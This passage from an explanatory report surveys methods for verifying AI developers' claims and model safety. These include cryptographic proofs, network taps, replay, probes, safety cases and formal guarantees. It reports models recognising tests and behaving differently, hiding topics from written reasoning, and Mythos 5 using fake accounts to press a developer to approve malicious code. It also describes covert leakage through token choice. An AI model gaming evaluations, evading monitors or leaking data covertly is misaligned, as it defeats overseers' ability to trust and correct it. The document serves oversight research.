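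All three systems prove what a model answered. Proving how a developer trained it is much harder, because each training step adds calculations to the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Liang and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove how a finished model performs. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model refuses harmful requests, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then returns a score with a proof that the committed model earned it. Proving the main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights,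 and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These timings are for separate parts, so a complete audit might take longer.

### Network taps

A developer could attach a perfect proof to every reply from an approved model and still be running another model on the same chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to close this gap by recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their design works as follows:

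1. Guards or cameras make sure that no information leaves except through known cables, and each cable passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet in which the developer could hide a message, such as unused address fields. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
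4. The developer stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
5. The verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the developer sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the output gives the same hash.

If the facility can reproduce everything the verifier picks, the developer probably told the truth about the rest. The developer would also have had little spare computing power for hidden work.

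The gateway has to satisfy two parties who don't trust each other. The verifier fears that the gateway will let secret messages out, and the developer fears that it will send the verifier more than hashes. They could agree to trust a single processor, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to assure a chip's integrity against a highly capable opponent. Someone could have tampered with the chip during design or manufacture, and the flaw might be impossible to repair.

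The design avoids this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. An optical splitter is a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can then calculate the same hashes itself and confirm that the cable carried nothing else. The verifier can also watch the output of the equipment that overwrites the packets.

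The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls, because whoever chose them could encode messages in them. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them by writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the developer's bits are 0110 and the verifier's are 1010, the result is 1100.

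Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data from a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They assumed very wasteful storage, so the real cost could be far lower. They expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware.

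The taps also record only what crosses the data centre's boundary, so a hidden job could run inside as long as its results stayed there or left very slowly. Cankaya and colleagues propose adding taps between the chips to detect such jobs, and they leave guarding the building to others.

### How many records to check

A verifier can't repeat every computation in a large data centre, so the network design depends on sampling. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random. The chance that any one record is honest is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *k* are honest is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The verifier finds at least one false record with probability

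1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 3,200 at random has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly affects this chance, provided it is much larger than the sample, so the verifier needs the same 3,200 checks for ten million records as for ten billion.

The fraction of false records matters a great deal:

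| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing routine cheating and poor at exposing a rare violation, however serious it is.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false record. If checking a false record exposes it only half the time, the verifier's 3,200 checks have about an 80% chance of catching at least one, instead of 96%. The records also have to be complete, since the verifier can't sample a record that was never made.

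Finally, the developer must not be able to influence which records are checked. If it calculates the sample from a hash of its own commitments, as in many zero-knowledge proofs, it can keep making small changes to the commitments until it gets a sample that suits it. Song allows for as many as 2^64 attempts. If half of the records are false, each attempt has a one in 2^105 chance of passing 105 checks, so the chance that any of the 2^64 attempts succeeds is at most one in 2^41, or about one in two trillion. In the network design, the verifier chooses the sample after receiving the hashes, so the developer can't retry and far fewer checks are enough.

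### Why exact replay is difficult

Repeating a computation on AI chips often gives a different answer. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

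An AI chip adds millions of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many other users' requests it is handling at the time. A different order can slightly change the result, which can make the model choose another word, and every word after that may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely word every time.

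A verifier would therefore accuse honest developers if it demanded an exact match, and miss cheating if it accepted any plausible answer. Karvonen and colleagues narrow the range of acceptable answers by having the verifier and the provider use the same seed, the starting number for the model's random choices. With a shared seed, the verifier's token matched the provider's more than 98% of the time. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three realistic alternatives, and the verifier could measure how far the provider's token was from the expected one.

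In tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly used a compressed, cheaper version of a model. Smaller changes were harder to detect. On one Qwen model, a slight increase in the randomness setting was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip.

Other researchers want to eliminate the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, repeats the calculation in a fixed order, and releases the text only after this check. *EigenAI* (2026) argues that settling disputes by rerunning a computation requires exact reproducibility, because otherwise people will argue about how closely the results must match. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes one of the best open models give identical results each time, reportedly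 with little loss of speed.

Exact replay would also make the network taps much more effective, because any variation that the verifier tolerates lets the developer hide a message in the model's choice of words. With a shared seed, the developer can hide only about 0.1 bits per token. But a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

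### Chips with built-in checks

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to put checks closer to the chip than taps and inspections do. A secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, would monitor the chip. It could report what the chip was doing or enforce rules, which governments could update without replacing the hardware. Related proposals would monitor the data that passes between a chip and its memory.

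Manufacturers have already used software inside chips to restrict how customers use them. Shavit mentions that Nvidia once limited how well some of its graphics chips could mine cryptocurrency. FlexHEG would be much more ambitious, and is still mostly a design.

Like other remote locks on chips, FlexHEG raises the fear that whoever controls it could shut down a rival's data centres. Even if several parties had to approve each update, a thief who stole the signing keys could do the same, and one flaw in a common design might expose every chip that uses it.

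Shavit recommends open designs for the security components so that hidden flaws are easier to find, and notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one such design. Extending these checks to personal computers would mean policing individual citizens, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable.

A chip that only keeps records is less dangerous than one that can be switched off remotely. A corrupted record might lead to a false accusation, but it wouldn't stop a hospital's computers. Recording seems the better place to start, although it reveals a violation only afterwards, when the developer may already have copied the forbidden model elsewhere.

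### Secrecy against verifiability

Training transcripts and network taps both require somebody to repeat the developer's private computations. Shavit would do this in a "trusted cluster", similar to the neutral data centre proposed for treaties. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest that taps around the facility could remove the need to trust the chips inside, but nobody has shown this in practice. Until someone does, their gateway avoids the need for a jointly trusted processor at one point in the system but leaves a similar problem at another.

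Zero-knowledge proofs do not need the shared facility, but those that take less computation tend to reveal more about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system that needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The lighter method committed to the whole run in about 6 milliseconds and needed very little time after that, but its proofs are almost 20 times as large because they include some of the model's activity and weights. Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the model each time. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a private model's weights, and therefore recommends the current version only for open models.

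A system that sometimes fails to prove an honest reply because of rounding can also leak information, since the failures depend on the hidden calculation. Song shows that someone who collects enough of these failures can learn something about the calculation.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not necessarily protect the verifier's secrets. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer sees the test questions as soon as it has committed to the model, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model and can't use any that are dangerous to reveal. Sealed hardware can hide both the questions and the model, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An auditor might reasonably use proofs for ordinary tests and sealed hardware for the few that need secret questions.

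### How mature the methods are

| Method | What researchers have tested | What the verifier still has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | Checks on training data, which caught the attacks known in 2023 | Honest records on the chips, and a trusted place to repeat the training |
| Trusted execution environments | Typical audit tests on Llama 3.1 | The chip's manufacturer, and nobody having tampered with the chip |
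| Zero-knowledge proofs | Replies from a 400-billion-weight model, for requests of 1,024 tokens; replies from smaller models for up to 16,384 tokens | The mathematics, and correct checking software |
| Network taps | Individual components, and a slow software simulation | Guards around the data centre, and accurate replay |
| Replay with a shared seed | Open models with 8 to 30 billion weights | A trusted copy of the model, and a good estimate of normal variation |

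Companies could start using replay and sealed hardware now for commercial disputes, such as whether a cloud provider is serving the model a customer paid for. Zero-knowledge proofs are close to being useful for the same purpose. None of the methods is ready to settle a dispute between governments.

### What the proofs can show about model C

In the earlier example, a company claims, "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests", while its programmers are using the untested model C.

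For model A, the company could now provide strong evidence. It commits to the weights on 1 March, an auditor chooses the test questions on 2 March, and the company proves A's score on 3 March. When programmers start using A on 5 March, the company can prove that the replies they receive come from the same weights. If an engineer had changed the model since 1 March, even slightly, its hash would not match the one the company committed to. Company records and interviews might well miss such a change.

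The proofs for model A do not show whether the data centre also ran model C. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. However, to rule out other models, they would also need to account for all the work the chips do. With network taps, the company would have to explain every reply that left the data centre, including those to its own programmers.

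But if C produced only one in a million of those replies, 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. The auditor would have a much better chance by sampling only the traffic to the company's own offices. If C produced 1% of that traffic, 299 checks would have a 95% chance of finding one of its replies. The auditor would need reliable records of where each reply went. The taps would not help if the programmers ran C on a computer outside the monitored data centre.

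If the company commits to its tests and pass mark in advance, it can also prove that it did not change them later. But a proof that model A answered 98% of the questions correctly is just as valid if the questions were trivial.

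## Can any evidence show that a model is safe?

Suppose the company's list of models is complete, its safety tests are nontrivial and have a demanding pass mark, and model A met that mark before any programmer used the model. An auditor who confirms all this has verified the example claim but still doesn't know whether model A is safe. The results show only what the model did in particular tests, but its safety depends on what it will do over the following months, often in situations nobody thought to test.

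Researchers have proposed four ways to strengthen the evidence that a model is safe: better tests of behaviour, access to what happens inside the model and the company, written arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable, and mathematical proof. How well each works depends on the claim it has to support. One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can help somebody break into a server. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work, because the evidence has to rule out sabotage in situations the tests didn't cover.

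### What a clean test record shows

Behavioural tests measure what the model does, which is what people care about. They require no theory of how the model works, and they give numerical results. If a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without one dangerous act, the formula for sampling data-centre records gives 95% confidence that it would act dangerously in fewer than 0.1% of such tasks. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

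A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A model that handles a million tasks a day could act dangerously in up to 1,000 of them.

The calculation also treats the trials as a random sample of the tasks the model will be given in use. Suppose that 99% of real tasks resemble the tests and 1% do not, perhaps because customers leave the model running for a week and no test lasted longer than an hour. The trials put no limit on the failure rate in that 1%. The upper bound for real use is therefore 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% bound from the trials, and more trials of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

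A developer can reduce this problem by basing its tests on records of real use. But people use a more capable model in new ways, and there are no records of those yet.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results become much less informative if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will fail 0.1% of them overall, and the auditor will underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, and running more tests will not help the auditor detect the danger.

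Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model can consider the question and decide that the situation is real, or decide that it is a test and behave as it would anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behavior.

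Evaluators have mostly learned about such suspicions by reading the reasoning models write as they work, but this is becoming less reliable. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models do this without being told to.

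AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own pre-deployment testing. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations of AI might change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

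Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2, using a scale of 1 to 10 on which 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

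A model may behave better during a test because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. The second possibility came up in July 2026, when Mythos 5, an earlier model, left the bounds of an AISI hacking test. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

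AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believed the situation was simulated. Good behaviour should be interpreted more cautiously, since a model that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave well.

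Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of being evaluated. Researchers might settle this by identifying the internal activity that accompanies suspicion of a test, suppressing it, and running the same tests again. If dangerous acts stayed equally rare, that would support the training explanation. If they became much more common, the original results were too favourable, provided the researchers had checked that suppression did not disrupt the model in other ways.

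### The case that behaviour can never be enough

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally that a model that hides an objective during every test leaves the same record as a model without that objective. An auditor who has only the record can't tell the two models apart, however long the record is.

Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 5%. If every model would pass the audit, with or without a hidden objective, a pass should leave that estimate at 5%. If the audit would detect a hidden objective one time in five, and models without one would always pass, a pass should lower the estimate to 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, which is a small change for the effort of an audit.

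The argument applies only to claims that something hidden is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence doesn't support the step from the test results to the claim.

They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access each one's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators routinely get. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, came closest to a match, because ordinary tests can measure much of what it claims. California's SB 53 did worst among the seven cases they studied most closely. They also criticise the EU AI Act for requiring human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output without specifying how to check that they have.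 A coloured map of the words that seemed to influence the model might meet the requirement without explaining what the model was doing.

The survey is weaker than the argument about hidden objectives. Its ratings depend partly on judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. SB 53 also requires a developer only to publish a framework and follow it, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that they are studying whether outsiders could verify the underlying safety claims, not whether a company has met its legal duties. That is a fair question, but it means the problem lies mainly in what readers infer from a company's disclosures, and less in what the law requires.

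A defender of behavioural tests can also point out that perfect concealment is an extreme case. Mythos 5 misbehaved openly during a test, and evaluators learned a lot from it. Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models. Researchers could get some of this evidence sooner by training hidden objectives into models and asking outside testers to find them, though a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

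### What an auditor gains from looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than a model's outputs, partly because there are too many possible inputs to try. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible 20-token inputs. An auditor with access to the weights can use them to guide the search.

An auditor can also gather evidence by training the model further. Suppose a model refuses or fails every question about making malicious software, but answers expertly after an hour of training on a few examples. It could hardly have learned the subject from so little, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The auditor can conclude that the model's safety depends on its refusals, which anyone who stole the weights could train away.

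Access to the weights also helps an auditor understand a fault. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one oddly worded question, an auditor who sees only the outputs can't easily tell whether the wording caused it or the model has a broader problem. Companies can object that the weights are valuable and each extra person with access is a security risk. That is a good reason for auditors to work under secure conditions, but it doesn't make output tests more informative.

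Since then, interpretability researchers have given auditors more ways to use this access. One of the simplest is the linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it gives honest and deceptive answers, then use the recordings to fit a weighted sum of that activity. A high total suggests deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic tests of concealment and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

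Even an accurate probe for deception would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to investigate.

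In another experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, one group gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. Probes have also revealed a "refusal cliff" in some reasoning models, in which internal signs of refusing a harmful request drop sharply partway through the model's reasoning, before it answers.

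The main objection is that interpretability is immature. Models can represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A popular method for separating these concepts has done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples. If so, an auditor could mistake a sophisticated measurement for an explanation. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their own proposal.

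They would therefore require three kinds of evidence to agree. Take the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons:

- A probe has to predict from the model's internal activity whether a request is of this kind.
- Switching off or replacing particular internal components has to make the model refuse less often, which shows that those components matter.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the pattern emerged during that training.

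An independent verifier would repeat the work in sealed hardware, using thresholds set in advance, and publish the result even if it failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes, and smaller versions of the component test, are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The full procedure is not yet feasible for models with 405 billion or more. Access is another obstacle because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to have access to the internals of all models only at the two highest assurance levels.

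Seth and Sankarapu accept that they would have to rethink the proposal if pilots show that the three comparisons are no better than good behavioural tests at telling well-behaved models from skilfully deceptive ones. If the evidence can't be made reproducible, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An auditor may also need to look inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speed of research is indirect evidence about safety, because a company that builds models faster has less time to study each one before starting the next.

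The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models.

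METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on how one analyses the data:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
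| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making about 23 months' worth of progress in a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called that figure substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the progress may not extend to messier work, and Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was.

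Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material was redacted, and list in general terms what it had seen.

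Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries METR. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's staff did not fully agree with each other. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The access nevertheless revealed information missing from the public record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that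 the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the public version alone gave readers little reason to suspect.

A second team could independently analyze the same data to show how much the result depends on METR's choices. Readers would have more reason to believe the estimate if the team also got a figure near two, whereas a figure of 1.2 would show that the evidence supports very different conclusions. Anthropic could also release the redacted measurements after a year or two, once they were less useful to competitors.

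### Safety cases

A regulator may have test results, probe scores and an outside assessment, and still have to decide whether the company may use the model. A safety case organises this evidence into an argument about a specific use of the model, with a main claim supported by smaller ones.

For model A, the main claim might be: "Model A is safe enough for our programmers to use for writing code over the next three months." A short safety case could rest on three supporting claims:

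1. **Model A rarely tries to insert harmful code.** In 3,000 realistic tasks it never did, so the company assumes a rate of at most 0.1%.
2. **Reviewers catch most harmful code.** A red team hid 200 flaws in ordinary-looking code, and the reviewers found 190, so they missed 5%.
3. **No code reaches the company's servers without review.** Engineers checked the access settings, and the red team failed to get round them.

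If all three hold, harmful code reaches the servers in at most 0.1% × 5% of tasks, or one in 20,000. The company can then decide whether to accept that risk.

This format helps a critic see where the argument could be wrong. The first claim assumes that the model did not recognise the tests. The second assumes that the model hides flaws no better than the red team does. If it hides them so well that reviewers miss half, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The critic might also ask whether the model could damage something other than code on the company's servers, or whether programmers will start using it for other work.

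A safety case can also reduce the need to know the model's objectives. Reviewers may catch harmful code whether it comes from a mistake or from a hidden objective. Some researchers therefore propose building safety cases around controls that would limit the damage even if a model were trying to cause harm. Seth and Sankarapu see this as a complement to studying the model's internals, since the controls have to keep working. AISI's findings cast doubt on controls that depend on monitoring what models write.

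Engineers already use safety cases for aircraft, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the comparison with AI has limits. Engineers know a lot about how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate. AI developers have no comparable list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail, so a safety case can look complete but omit the most serious danger.

The writer of a safety case may also start with the conclusion. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that people preparing the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

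An AI company that has announced a release date faces a similar temptation. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the written argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The conclusion could still have been true, but the review shows that an outside reader with enough detail can find weak steps in an argument, which is a large part of the reason for writing it down.

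Companies could make it easier to reach an unwelcome conclusion by paying a second team to write the strongest case that the model is unsafe, and by stating before testing which results would stop the release. Researchers could also test whether reviewing safety cases works by giving independent reviewers a set of cases, some with serious flaws planted in the evidence or reasoning, and counting how many flaws they find. Regulators should put little trust in an approved case if reviewers missed half of the planted flaws, but could have more confidence in the format if nearly all were found. Even then, reviewers might miss dangers that nobody had thought to include in the test.

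### Mathematical guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want developers to prove that an AI system will keep within stated limits, or at least prove an upper bound on the chance that it won't. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

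A small example shows how these fit together. Suppose an AI controls the cooling in a vaccine store:

- The world model states that the temperature never rises by more than 0.4°C in a minute, and that it always falls when the cooling is at full power.
- The specification requires the temperature never to exceed 8°C.
- The system reads the temperature every minute and must use full cooling whenever it reads 7.5°C or more.

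If a reading is below 7.5°C, the temperature can't reach 7.9°C before the next reading. If the reading is between 7.5°C and 8°C, the cooling comes on and the temperature falls. A store that starts below 8°C therefore never exceeds it. This proof covers every possible sequence of temperatures, which no number of test runs could do, and it holds whether or not the AI suspects that somebody is watching.

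But the proof depends on the world model and the specification. If somebody leaves the door open on a hot day and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The specification has a worse flaw, because it sets no lower limit. The AI could keep the store at −10°C and ruin any vaccine that must not freeze, yet it would still satisfy the specification and the proof would still be correct.

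The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them. Possible uses included running electricity grids. Engineers already have good mathematical models of grids and can state many of a grid's limits in numbers, so this seems a sensible place to start.

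A general-purpose assistant is a much harder case. Its world model would have to predict how people respond to what it writes, and its specification would have to define harm. The same sentence about medicine doses might save one reader and endanger another. Even a very strong proof depends on its assumptions. If the proof puts the chance of harm at one in a million, but the world model has a 1% chance of leaving out something important, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%.

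AI systems can now write long proofs that an ordinary program checks line by line. This removes a major practical objection to formal proofs, which was that they took skilled people a great deal of time. But it doesn't help anyone decide what to prove. Suppose a model writes a program with a proof that the program never changes a file outside its own folder. The checker can confirm the proof in seconds, and a programmer can then run the program without worrying that it will change other folders. But the program might still delete everything in its own folder or email the contents to a stranger, because the specification didn't forbid either.

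An AI could write the specification too, but someone would still have to check that it captures what people meant, which requires human judgement about the subject. Proofs that are easy to produce may make this problem worse. A company under pressure could try different specifications until it found one that its system met, then advertise the system as "provably safe". Customers would need to read the specification to know what the company had promised.

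Developers can find out how serious this problem is in a particular field. Before a gatekeeper runs part of an electricity grid, developers could ask grid engineers who didn't help design the gatekeeper to look for plans that meet the specification but would still cause harm. If the engineers stopped finding such plans after several rounds of corrections, and the system then ran for a few years without an unexpected accident, there would be good grounds for trusting the guarantee in that field. If every round turned up new harmful plans, the developers would have to narrow what the system was allowed to do, however many proofs it could write.

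## Who pays the checkers, and do their findings change anything?

Strong evidence about an AI model protects people only if the checker reports it honestly and somebody acts on it. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a bad result, and a company can ignore even a frank report.

### What companies did about serious findings

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues counted how often AI companies visibly respond to outside evaluators. They published the results in November 2026 in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings:

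| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

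The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as other people's concerns.

A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives useful advice on attacking a water plant. The statement "After the institute's report, we added a filter for questions about pump controllers" would probably count. "We continually improve our safeguards" would be too vague to count, and adding the same filter without mentioning the report would not count either.

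The 86% therefore does not measure how often companies failed to act. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, because describing the fix would show attackers where to look or because its lawyers do not want to admit the fault. It may also have withdrawn the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in March 2026, Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. But METR's public report described no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to act on the findings.

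Companies documented a proper response to 25 of the 179 findings, which suggests that the true share they dealt with is between 14% and 100%, since they may have dealt with others without documenting it. Researchers could narrow this range by repeating the original tests on each company's current models. If most of the faults were gone, the missing documentation would matter less, although the faults might have disappeared for unrelated reasons. Until someone repeats the tests, customers can't tell whether a company fixed a fault when it didn't document a response.

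Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. This is partly because American officials had few ways to compel developers to act for most of the period, as California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

A campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies, which can carry on until outsiders show that a model is dangerous. The Belfer count lends this some support, because even when outsiders found a serious hazard, the public record usually shows no specific response. But the burden of proof depends more on the law than on the tests. If a government required developers to pass an outside evaluation before release, the same tests would put the burden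 on the developer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

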